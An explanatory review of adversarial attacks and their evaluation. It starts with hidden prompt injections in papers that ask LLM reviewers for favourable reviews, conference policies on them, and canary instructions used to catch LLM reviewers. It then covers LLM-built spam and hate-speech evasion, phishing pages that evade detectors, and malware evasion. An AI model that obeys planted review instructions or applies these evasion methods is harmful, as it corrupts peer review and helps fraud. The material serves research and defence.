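In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the "lazy reviewers" defence in its *Publication Ethics*. It said that hiding an instruction to obtain a favourable review is misconduct even if reviewers are forbidden to use LLMs, just as offering a bribe is misconduct even though reviewers may not accept one. It accepted instructions that only detect LLM use. The organisers had found a handful of offending papers among those already accepted, but did not reject them because the conference was about a week away. For 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) similarly treats an author's hidden request for a positive review as attempted collusion, and holds the reviewer responsible for whatever the LLM writes.

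For its 2026 conference, ICML banned authors from using prompt injection and said it would screen papers for it. In February it added that it would not penalise instructions that only try to detect LLM use. The penalties also became harsher. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the conference might reject every paper by any author of an offending paper, even authors who had not known about the injection. This gave senior researchers with many submissions a reason to check their co-authors' work, which could make detection before submission more likely.

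*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then hid their own instructions in every submission, telling an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests before the deadline, most leading LLMs followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

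The trap caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs but had used them to write 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues admit that the trap is easy to avoid once people know about it, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. It probably caught only the most careless users, who pasted in the paper and copied out the answer. But the random phrases made it hard for them to deny using an LLM. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

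The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used the same approach in 2026 and tried harder to preserve its trap. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the organising committee declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the trap less effective. The secrecy misled one reviewer, Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover. He found hidden text in a paper and at first rejected it because he thought the authors were responsible, but changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. When organisers also hide instructions, a reviewer who finds one can no longer assume that the author put it there, and an author who did can try to blame the organisers. The organisers can check that claim against the original submission, but a reviewer may not be able to.

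Hidden instructions were still turning up in November 2026. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found one in a preprint, in tiny type that matched the colour of a graph. It asked for a "balanced but ultimately good" review, which would look less suspicious than unbroken praise. Brown found it by searching the file for the word "Ignore". Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a different paper the same month, after its authors confirmed that they had hidden an instruction in the revised manuscript. Such an instruction helps an author only during review, but if they forget to remove it, anyone can find it years later.

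Authors can avoid this risk by influencing the LLM with visible text. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested whether rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, would get better reviews from AI. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time. It raised the average rating on a ten-point scale by 1.31 with one model and 0.88 with another, and it took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. Gal notes that the changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. A search for hidden text would not find them, and a challenged author could say that he had tried to write a clearer abstract.

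## Who decides that content has survived or that an input looks genuine?

The reworded abstracts in Gal's experiment would be useless to an author if they no longer described the same research. A program can count the words or pixels an attacker has changed, but people have to judge whether a text still makes the same point, a picture still shows the same person, or a login page looks real. Depending on the attack, the judge is the viewer of a pirated broadcast, the reader of a spam message, or the account holder looking at a fake bank page.

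### Copied videos and forbidden pictures

Services that search for copies of known pictures or videos often use perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints designed to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly. A toy version shrinks a picture to two rows of four cells and records 1 for each cell that is brighter than average and 0 for the others.

| Version | Top row | Bottom row | Fingerprint | Bits changed |
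|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | 1110 0100 | – |
| Brightened by 0.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 1110 0100 | 0 |
| Mirrored | 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0111 0010 | 4 |

If every bit were a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would also differ in four of the eight bits on average. The toy service therefore can't distinguish the mirrored picture from an unrelated one, although anyone watching a mirrored boxing match would recognize the fight. The service could store mirrored fingerprints too, but the pirate could then try cropping or tilting the picture. Real fingerprints are longer and harder to alter, but the pirate can still make changes that everybody can see.

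Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates already make large and obvious changes of this kind, and that some film a television screen. Visible changes don't hurt pirates until viewers start to leave, and even then pirates may accept the loss. For example, if 1,000 people would watch an unaltered stream that the service blocks after 10 minutes, and 950 would watch a badly cropped one that lasts 30 minutes, the cropped stream gets 28,500 minutes of viewing instead of 10,000.

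Whether the content of a compromising picture survives alteration depends on who is looking. A blurred or recoloured photograph may hide the victim's identity from strangers but not from colleagues, who know the face, the haircut and the room. Human moderators are usually strangers to the victim. If they judge the picture by whether they can recognise the person, they may decide that the content has not survived and leave up a picture that achieves the harasser's goal.

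### Does a reworded text still mean the same?

Rewording a text can fail in two ways. If an attacker changes "The food was good" to "The food was edible", the sentence reads naturally but no longer praises the food. If the attacker changes it to "The food was benevolent", readers can still guess that the writer was pleased, but they may doubt that a person wrote it. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) call a text valid if people give it the same label as the original, and natural if they think a person wrote it. Validity is a form of content preservation, and naturalness makes an input non-suspicious.

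Most papers that proposed text attacks had barely tested with people whether the meaning survived or the text looked genuine. Dyrmishi and colleagues found only six that tested both, five of them with fewer than ten participants. They therefore recruited 378 people to judge texts from nine published attacks, all of which replace words. The texts were film and business reviews, altered so that models misclassified them as positive or negative. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews and said whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered reviews beside the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

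The table shows four of the nine attacks and the overall results.

| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

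When readers labelled text altered by CLARE, they agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. CLARE chooses replacements with a language model that predicts which words fit a gap, and both "good" and "bad" fit "The food was ___". This may be why it tends to change a review's verdict. If an attack makes a favourable review unfavourable and the classifier labels it negative, the classifier is right, but a test that assumes the original label still applies counts this as a success for the attacker.

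If an attacker needs both validity and naturalness, the success rate can be lower than the figure in either column. Readers gave the altered reviews their original label 71.9% of the time and did not suspect alteration 39.7% of the time, so both happened in between 12% and 40% of cases. For the unaltered reviews, the same calculation gives between 67% and 79%.

The results for Kuleshov show that we need to define "content" as well as choose who judges it. Readers nearly always recovered the correct label from the altered texts, but gave those texts low scores for meaning when they could see the originals. That might be enough for an attacker who wants to damage a restaurant's reputation, but not for a spammer whose message has to include the right price and telephone number.

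Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that invalid or unnatural texts are not a relevant threat, because malicious text must ultimately work on people. This is convincing for validity, but not always for naturalness. A phisher who pretends to be a bank needs natural text, but an insult can still hurt when the reader notices that the writer has disguised a few words to get past a filter. They accept that the right criteria depend on the threat model. Participants in their study knew that some of the texts had been altered by computer, so they were probably more suspicious than people who read reviews to choose a restaurant.

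Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed one of their findings. They report that readers suspected alteration in 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammar errors and in 73.0% of those in which they saw none. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the two percentages are swapped, and readers were more suspicious of texts with bad grammar. Other figures fit this explanation. BERTAttack had the fewest errors of any attack when readers saw its texts alone, but the most added errors when they also saw the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues published the answers, so anyone can check how they were counted.

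### When a language model is the judge

Because asking hundreds of people is slow, many researchers use software instead, but it can be a poor substitute. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people comparing altered reviews with the originals reported added errors in 40.6%.

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used LLMs both to alter messages and to judge how similar they remained to the originals. In their more elaborate attack, one LLM explains why the target classifier gave a message its label, such as spam, and another turns the explanation into instructions for changing the message. A third rewrites the message, and a fourth scores its similarity to the original. If the new version fails to fool the target or scores too low, the process repeats, up to eight times. In a simpler and cheaper attack, one LLM does the first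 three jobs.

Sultana and colleagues tested both attacks on classifiers built from GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Against GPT-4o, the elaborate attack succeeded on 96.8% of hateful or offensive messages and 51.5% of spam texts. Against Llama, the simpler attack appeared to disguise spam texts better, succeeding on 74.0% compared with 63.5% for the elaborate one. But when the researchers read the simpler attack's messages, they found that many were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Llama, which was also the similarity judge in this test, had still given these messages high scores, so the 74.0% includes some that would have been useless to a spammer.

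The passing score was also somewhat arbitrary. Llama gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, so the researchers set the threshold at 6. With GPT-4o as the judge, they used 7 because it produced better examples. They recommend GPT-4o for judging similarity, but even a better LLM's score is only an estimate of what the message's recipient would understand.

### Fake pages that have to fool two audiences

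A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords or card numbers. It has to get past an automatic detector and then convince the visitor, who counts as a hostile observer because he would leave if he noticed the fraud. He isn't shown the genuine page for comparison, so the phishing page only has to be non-suspicious, rather than indistinguishable from the genuine one.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether changes that fool a phishing detector make visitors suspicious. They trained a detector that caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They altered phishing pages in four ways and kept the versions that got past the detector. They also used real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. The 470 participants, who knew the study was about phishing, each looked at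 screenshots of 15 pages, seven of them legitimate. Half of the participants saw unaltered phishing pages and the other half saw altered ones.

| Phishing pages | Share that participants recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| With added typos | 85% |
| With extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

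A new background changes far more of the screen than a few misspelled words, but participants hardly noticed it. Only 4% of the comments analysed for pages with a new background mentioned the background, while 74% of those for pages with typos mentioned the typos. One participant, a Wells Fargo customer who had checked their account just before the study, said a fake Wells Fargo page was genuine.

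The typos may still be worthwhile for the phisher, even if most people notice them. Suppose he puts up 1,000 unaltered pages and one person tries to visit each. The detector lets 20 through, and they fool about 10 people. If he adds typos and 100 of the 1,000 pages get through, they fool about 15. A new background would work better if it evaded the detector as often.

The results for the real pages are harder to interpret because there is no earlier version of each page to compare it with. Participants recognised these pages more often than the unaltered phishing pages from the researchers' collection, but the phishers' tricks may have made people suspicious, or the pages may have been badly made from the start.

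In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues focus on logos, which they describe as the part of a page that visual detectors rely on to identify a brand. They redrew logos in other fonts or with an image generator, keeping the brand's style but making the logos visibly different. In studies with 150 people, they found a detection rate of 0.59 for the resulting pages. Real phishers are often less careful. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* examined 451,000 real phishing sites and lists simple tricks, such as removing the logo, among the three main ways attackers evade these detectors.

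An attacker can also leave the logo unchanged but delay its appearance. Visual detectors analyze a screenshot, which some take about two seconds after the page begins to load. Yuan, Rado and colleagues exploit this in *I can't recognize (yet)*. If only a quarter of the logo has appeared by the time of the screenshot, the detection rate of two leading research detectors falls to zero. The visitor sees the complete logo moments later, so the screenshot differs from the page the visitor finally sees, which may contain no visible change.

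Yuan, Rado and colleagues showed 247 people videos of pages loading. In the first part, which did not mention phishing, participants compared a page that loaded in one second with a version that took two to five seconds, and rated 73% of the pairs as similar or identical. In the second part, the researchers explained that phishing sites may tamper with loading and asked how far participants would trust each page. Participants trusted 72% of the altered pages. The rate ranged from 57% for the most heavily delayed version to 83% for a logo that sharpened within two seconds. The second part is closer to what a phisher needs, because victims see only one version of the page.

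Warning participants about phishing probably makes them better at spotting it, but without a warning they may not consider whether a page is real. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, advertised their study as a survey on website content. Its 126 participants saw 18 real phishing pages that had evaded a deployed detector, plus two legitimate pages. For each, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the screenshot showed a webpage of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, but some people may have agreed just because they recognised the brand. Yuan, Hao and colleagues similarly argue that the lack of a warning may have made the answers unreliable.

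### Measuring the gap

A detection rate of 59% is hard to interpret by itself, because someone who called every page phishing would catch all the fakes without being able to tell them from real pages. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's formula avoids this problem by using ζ, the absolute difference between the rates at which the distinguisher D flags adversarial and benign inputs.

If D flags 30% of adversarial inputs and 5% of benign ones, ζ is 0.25. On an equal mixture of the two, D correctly classifies 30% of the adversarial inputs and 95% of the benign ones, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%. When D flags adversarial inputs at least as often as benign ones, its accuracy on an equal mixture is ½ + ζ/2, so a ζ of zero means that D does no better than random guessing.

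Because ζ is an absolute difference, it would again be 0.25 if D flagged 5% of adversarial inputs and 30% of benign ones, even though the adversarial inputs would look more genuine than the benign ones. Fenaux and Kerschbaum took the idea from cryptography, where the absolute difference makes sense because an opponent who is reliably wrong can reverse his answers, but a bank customer who doesn't know he is reliably wrong can't.

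The human studies give the following gaps.

| Adversarial inputs | Benign inputs | Rates of suspicion | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews altered by the nine attacks | Unaltered reviews | 60.3% and 21.4% | 0.39 |
| All altered phishing pages | Legitimate pages | 62% and 12% | 0.50 |
| Phishing pages with typos | Legitimate pages | 85% and 12% | 0.73 |
| All altered phishing pages | Unaltered phishing pages | 62% and 51% | 0.11 |
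| Phishing pages with typos | Unaltered phishing pages | 85% and 51% | 0.34 |

The choice of comparison matters a great deal for the phishing pages. Comparing them with legitimate pages shows whether visitors can tell fraud from the real thing. Unaltered phishing pages aren't benign in the ordinary sense, but using them as the baseline shows how much suspicion the alteration adds. The two comparisons use different groups of participants, so small differences between their results mean little. To measure the effect of slow loading, we would need to compare the 72% trust rate for slow-loading pages with the same participants' trust rate for pages that load normally.

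### What counts as stealthy

Under Fenaux and Kerschbaum's weaker condition, an input is stealthy if

ζ(n) ∈ O(log(n)/n),

where n is the number of inputs in the adversarial and benign sets together. This means that there is some constant c for which ζ(n) is at most c × log(n)/n once n is large enough. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the largest permitted gap is about 0.007 for 1,000 inputs and 0.000014 for a million. If half the inputs are adversarial, D would flag at most three or four more adversarial inputs than benign ones among the thousand, and about seven more among the million. A gap of 0.25 would mean 125 more among the thousand.

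The condition is very hard to apply to a real attack. In any single collection, every gap satisfies the condition if c is large enough. For example, a gap of 0.25 among 1,000 inputs satisfies it with c = 37. The condition rules out gaps only when the collections keep growing, and then it rules out any constant gap, even 0.001. But the photographs of a given size form a fixed set, and the definition does not specify how the sets should grow.

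Testing the condition on people would also take a very large study. If people flag about 5% of benign inputs, distinguishing a gap of 0.007 from chance would require roughly 8,000 judgements of adversarial inputs and another 8,000 of benign ones, whereas Yuan, Hao and colleagues collected 7,050 in total. A simpler rule, such as "the gap is below 0.05 for this kind of observer", would be less elegant, but it could be tested.

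### One number for many inputs

Fenaux and Kerschbaum call a single input x "indistinguishable" or "stealthy", but ζ is a property of two sets. Suppose people flag 30% of a phisher's 100 pages on average. Everyone may flag the same 30 pages, or each page may be flagged by 30% of visitors. The gap is the same in both cases, and the definition would give all 100 pages the same status. In the first case, however, the phisher can find the 70 pages that nobody flags by showing all 100 to a few friends, and then use only those 70.

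Real phishing pages vary in this way. In the study by Draganovic and colleagues, the first five pages had average ratings of around 4.5 out of 5, while a Netflix page that looked nothing like the original received about 2.8 from men and 3.3 from women. An average over all 18 pages hides both the pages that would fool nearly everyone and those that a defender could rely on visitors to spot.

The formula also gives D only one input at a time. This suits the bank customer, who has no original to consult, but not content preservation, where D must judge whether the new version still shows or means what the old one did. For that, D would have to see both versions, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants did when they rated how well the meaning had survived.

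### Which human does D stand for?

D always returns the same answer for the same input, but people disagree with one another. In the study of reworded reviews, participants with professional English recognised altered texts 64.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for native speakers and 57.0% for people with limited working English. Yuan and colleagues found that people who already knew about phishing scored about 3.6 percentage points higher overall. People were slightly worse at judging pages of brands whose websites they often visited, perhaps because familiarity made them overconfident.

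Suspicion can change within a single session. In Draganovic and colleagues' questionnaire, people who were heavily involved with IT started out as trusting as those who used it only when they had to, but were much more sceptical by the second half. But everyone saw the pages in the same order, with the most convincing fakes first, so the heavily involved group may have become more suspicious or may have been better at spotting the less convincing fakes.

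How long people look also matters. Draganovic and colleagues asked participants to spend no more than 15 seconds on each rating. Yuan, Hao and colleagues' participants spent an average of 18 minutes on a 15-page questionnaire and had to write down what had influenced them. Someone in a hurry to pay a bill may look at a login page for two seconds.

The gap between how often adversarial and benign inputs are flagged also depends on the number of observers. If a single person flags 30% of adversarial inputs and 5% of benign ones, and five people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is 83% for an adversarial input and 23% for a benign one. The gap rises from 25 to about 61 percentage points for the same attack. One complaint may be enough to take down a phishing page, but the phisher keeps the passwords of everyone who had already logged in.

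## How is an attack modelled when the altered object must still work?

Malware mostly has to work on a computer rather than convince a person. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) compares it with a spam message that imitates a bank. The spammer can alter the bank's logo only slightly, because readers still have to recognise it. A malware author can double the size of a program as long as it still steals passwords or encrypts the disk. The distance between the original and altered programs is therefore a poor measure of how realistic the attack is.

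Gilmer and colleagues' payload-constrained action space fits a malware author who has the source code and can write a new program. Someone who has bought malware without the source code starts from that program and can make only the changes their tools allow. Most experiments model the buyer. Researchers alter an existing malicious program and test whether the new version evades the detector and still does the same job. A detector that passes this test might still miss a newly written program.

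### Problem space and feature space

Many malware detectors examine a program without running it, which is fast and safe. The detector first extracts a list of numbers, such as how many functions the program uses or which permissions it requests, and a classifier then scores the list. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns each program z into its list of features x = φ(z). (It is unrelated to Biggio and Roli's Φ, the space of possible modifications.)

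For digital photographs, the two spaces practically coincide. An attacker who wants a pixel to have a certain brightness can write that value into the file, and the result is still a picture. But nobody can rebuild a program from a few counts of what it contains. Some lists of features match many programs, and others match none. An attacker who knows which feature values would fool the classifier still has to find a working program that has them. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

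Network intrusion detectors raise the same problem, because many of them score a summary of each connection, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that a feature-space attack simulates a longer connection by overwriting the duration value. A real attacker could do that only if they controlled the part of the detector that computes the summary. Otherwise, they have to make the connection itself last longer.

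Some summaries are also impossible. For example, a packet sent with the common protocol TCP cannot exceed 64 kilobytes. Many features also depend on one another. If a summary records 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 500 bytes per packet, an attacker cannot raise the average to 900 without changing the packet count or the byte total.

### A toy program with three features

Suppose a torch app secretly sends the phone owner's address book to a server. A toy detector measures three features:

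- c is 1 if the app reads the address book and 0 if it does not.
- n is the number of places where the app opens a network connection.
- s is the number of ordinary screens the user can open.

The detector computes the score 4c + n − 2s and flags any app that scores 0 or more. The torch app has one connection and one screen, so it scores 3. The table shows what happens when the attacker tries to lower the score.

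| Change | Features (c, n, s) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | The detector flags the app |
| Set c to 0 | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | The numbers pass, but no working version of the app has them |
| Add a weather screen and a news screen | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | The app works, but the detector flags it |
| Add a clock and a calculator | (1, 1, 3) | −1 | The app works and passes |

The attack in the second row succeeds in feature space, where c is just a number, but it fails in problem space because an app that never reads the address book can't send it to anyone.

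In the third row, the attacker wanted to change only the number of screens, which would have brought the score down to −1. But weather and news screens each need a connection of their own, and these raise the score again. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η. If T is the change to the program and δ the change the attacker wanted in its features, then

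φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Here x is (1, 1, 1), δ is (0, 0, 2) and η is (0, 2, 0). Side effects can also help the attacker by lowering the score further. The attacker usually can't calculate them in advance for real programs, because the same addition may have different side effects in different programs.

An l∞ budget of 1 lets each feature change by at most 1, so it permits the impossible app in the second row and forbids the two extra screens in the last row, even though they are easy to add.

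### The four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues propose four constraints that anyone designing a problem-space attack should state. The torch app with a clock and a calculator satisfies all of them.

| Constraint | Symbol | Requirement | The altered torch app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | 𝒯 | The attacker is able to make the change | He can add screens, though he cannot remove code |
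| Preserved semantics | Υ | The program behaves as before in every test in a suite | A test address book still reaches the test server |
| Plausibility | Π | An analyst would take the program for a genuine one | Extra tools are unremarkable in a torch app |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Λ | Automatic cleaning does not undo the change | The new screens work, so software that strips out unused code leaves them in |

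If the attacker added 40 screens instead of two, the score would fall much further, but an analyst would wonder why a torch app needs so many. If he added two screens that no menu led to, the cleaning software could remove them and the score would return to 3.

Together, the four constraints form the set Γ. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise f(φ(T(z))) over all T in 𝒯, subject to T(z) satisfying Γ,

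where f is a number that is negative when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The altered program must give the same result as z in every test in Υ and pass every check in Π. For every cleaning program A in Λ, it must also satisfy A(T(z)) = T(z), which means that cleaning leaves it exactly as it was. This is stricter than the attacker needs, because he would not mind if cleaning changed the program and the classifier still accepted it.

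Quiring (2021), in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, recommends a fifth constraint for advanced attacks. The attack should not depend on a mismatch between what the detector reads and what the computer uses. Such a mismatch occurs when part of a file affects the detector's score but has no function. A defender can stop an attack that relies on this by making the detector ignore that part.

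Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two theorems about how the spaces are related. Let Ω be the set of feature changes that are consistent with Γ. A problem-space attack can exist only if some change in Ω fools the classifier. If such a change exists and the attacker can produce every change in Ω exactly, without side effects, he can always find an attack. An attacker editing a digital photograph has this degree of control because he can set each pixel independently, but one editing a program rarely does.

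The first theorem lets defenders check a detector quickly, because searching through lists of numbers is much faster than searching through programs. But the check is sound only if Ω includes everything the attacker can do. Suppose a tester lets the attacker add at most one screen to the torch app. The lowest possible score is then 1, so the detector appears safe, but an attacker who adds two suitable screens evades it.

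### An experiment with 170,000 Android apps

To test their model, Pierazzi and colleagues collected 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They counted an app as harmless if no VirusTotal scanner flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest. They trained two detectors on a random two-thirds of the apps. DREBIN is a linear classifier that checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features.

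The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the detector and could add code from harmless apps but could not remove any code. The researchers made sure the added code would never run, so each app should behave as before. They also installed and started each altered app in an emulator, which simulates a phone.

Before the attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. Pierazzi and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the detected apps, but this excludes those on which their code-insertion software failed. If those are counted as failures, the success rate was 89.5% against DREBIN and 80.4% against Sec-SVM. When the attacker wanted the apps to look clearly harmless, rather than barely so, the rates were 85.0% and 73.3%. The researchers attribute the failures to bugs in the software rather than to a limit on the attack. That is plausible,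 but an attacker who used the same software would have the same bugs. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but the altered apps were hardly different in size and complexity from those that evaded DREBIN, so the extra changes were little burden to him. Counting changed features, as in the original tests of Sec-SVM, therefore overestimated its protection. The hardening also reduced detection of unaltered malicious apps, of which Sec-SVM missed 31% and DREBIN 10%.

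The experiment tested plausibility less thoroughly. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that code taken from real apps is realistic by design, and they found that most altered apps were within the normal range for harmless apps on measures such as size. However, they did not ask analysts to inspect the apps, and people may notice things that such measures don't capture.

### Passing the tests and doing the same job

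No general procedure can determine whether any two programs behave identically. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preserved semantics by a test suite, which can show only that the tested behaviour survived. Their own test is what they call a smoke test, a quick check for basic damage. It would catch an app that crashed on launch but could easily miss one that crashed an hour later, when it tried to send the address book. They rely mainly on the argument that code which never runs cannot change what an app does.

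An attack needs better tests if it comes with no argument that the altered object will still work. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier attack on Android detectors broke most of the apps it altered, and the failures occurred after ten or more changes on average. Evading the Sec-SVM detector takes more than 50 changes.

Running more tests helps, but slowly. If a change breaks a program in 1% of situations, the chance that 100 random tests all miss the fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and 300 tests all miss it about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can check whether it is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use for safety, and hide its harmful behaviour there. Neither the original nor a broken copy would then do anything harmful, so the copy would pass. Quiring gives a subtler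 example of two functions that are interchangeable except when the computer runs out of memory.

A weak test suite overstates the threat because it counts broken programs as successful attacks. A suite that is too strict can understate the threat. If an altered program evades the detector but works on only 90 of 100 phones, a suite that requires identical behaviour rejects it, even though the attacker would prefer it to an original that the detector blocks on all 100.

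The right test of whether an altered object still works depends on the attacker's goal. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) considers attackers who send false messages inside a car, and compares the shapes of the original and altered signals to judge whether the attack would still have the intended effect on the vehicle. This comparison is much closer to the attacker's goal than checking that the messages are valid.

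### Attacks on numbers and attacks on working objects

For a long time, most research on network intrusion detectors avoided these difficulties by altering only the feature values. Apruzzese and colleagues list 39 entries in a table of attacks published up to March 2021, and only five altered the traffic itself. For 22 of the 39, the researchers had not checked that the altered samples were still valid and malicious.

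However, attacks on real traffic can be effective. In one of the five, detection fell from 99.9% to 70%, although the attacker knew only some of the detector's features and never queried it. In another, the attacker used a few dozen queries to evade a botnet detector in almost 80% of cases (botnets are networks of hijacked computers). *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also accepts that feature changes may not correspond to any possible packets, but reports that evasion is still achievable in practice.

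Apruzzese and colleagues do not count entirely new malware as an adversarial attack because, they say, adversarial attacks make small and imperceptible changes. This brings back the narrow definition of an adversarial example, even though people do not compare packet streams by eye.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked AdvDA, a detector that adapts to new Windows malware from a few labelled samples, in both feature space and problem space. An attack that changed the malware's features within an l∞ budget succeeded every time, while one that altered real programs and kept them working succeeded 13% of the time. Additional training reduced these rates to as low as 3.2% and 5.1% respectively, but training against one attack did not protect the detector from the other.

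The gap between 100% and 13% reflects the attacker's knowledge as well as the need for a working program, since the feature-space attack was white-box and the other was black-box. The Android experiment suggests that an attacker with full knowledge can do much better even when the programs have to work, though it involved a simpler kind of classifier.

Some programs may have no successful attack. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that no search method can succeed if the detector still flags every working variant within the attacker's reach. The torch app is an example if its attacker can add only one screen. Defenders who want evasive variants as extra training data may therefore get few or none from a given program.

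Recent studies tend to be more explicit about which space they test. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes the ELSA-RAMD benchmark for Android detectors, which has a separate track in which the attacker modifies the apps themselves rather than their features. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) changed the features of network traffic without checking whether network protocols would allow the result. They therefore present their findings as a weakness of the model and do not claim that an attacker could generate all of the traffic.

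### Features that are costly to change

Defenders can also choose what the detector measures. The attacker beat the toy detector because each new screen lowered the score, so the defender might drop the screen count and use only 4c + n. The torch app would then score 5, and nothing the attacker added could reduce it. But a harmless messaging app that reads the address book, has three connections and offers eight screens would score 7 instead of −9. Any threshold low enough to catch the torch app would also flag the messaging app.

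Gimenez and colleagues study a general version of this defence. A monotonic detector is one whose score never falls when a feature increases. If the attacker's changes can only increase features, then

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

for every program P′ that he can make from P, where f is the detector's score and τ its threshold. In other words, a program that the detector catches stays caught however much he changes it. Unlike a guarantee under the standard rules, this one has no budget.

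The guarantee requires features that the attacker cannot reduce. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of functions a program imports. They compared detectors using these features with detectors using EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. They ran eight function-preserving attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. In the table, robustness is the share of these programs that the detector still caught under every attack. AUC measures ordinary detection as the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

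| Detector | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

Changing the features made every detector in the table much harder to evade. The nearest-neighbours detector, which labels a program by the most similar programs in its training data, went from 0% to 93.5%. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest with the 40 features, which lost only 1.6 points of AUC compared with EMBER.

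The monotonic trees lost far more detection performance in exchange for their guarantee. With the 40 features, the ordinary neural network also stopped all eight attacks and was considerably better at detection, but a ninth attack might still beat it. With EMBER, even the monotonic trees were easy to evade, because some EMBER features are proportions, which an attacker can lower without removing anything. If a character makes up 10 of the 100 characters in a program's readable text, adding 100 other characters reduces its share from 10% to 5%.

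Choosing features by hand takes expert knowledge, so Gimenez and colleagues also tried an automatic method. It used 1,033 altered programs and kept only the EMBER features that the alterations never decreased. A random forest using these features had an AUC of 95.2%, and none of the eight attacks evaded it. However, the altered programs appear to come from the same software as the test attacks, and a different attack might decrease a feature that these did not.

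The guarantee for the 40 features also assumes that the attacker has bought finished malware and can only add to it. Gimenez and colleagues accept that attackers can change almost any feature at least partly, and a malware author with the source code can remove imported functions or write a different program. If buyers had a tool that let them do the same, the guarantee would no longer hold, even if the detector had not changed.

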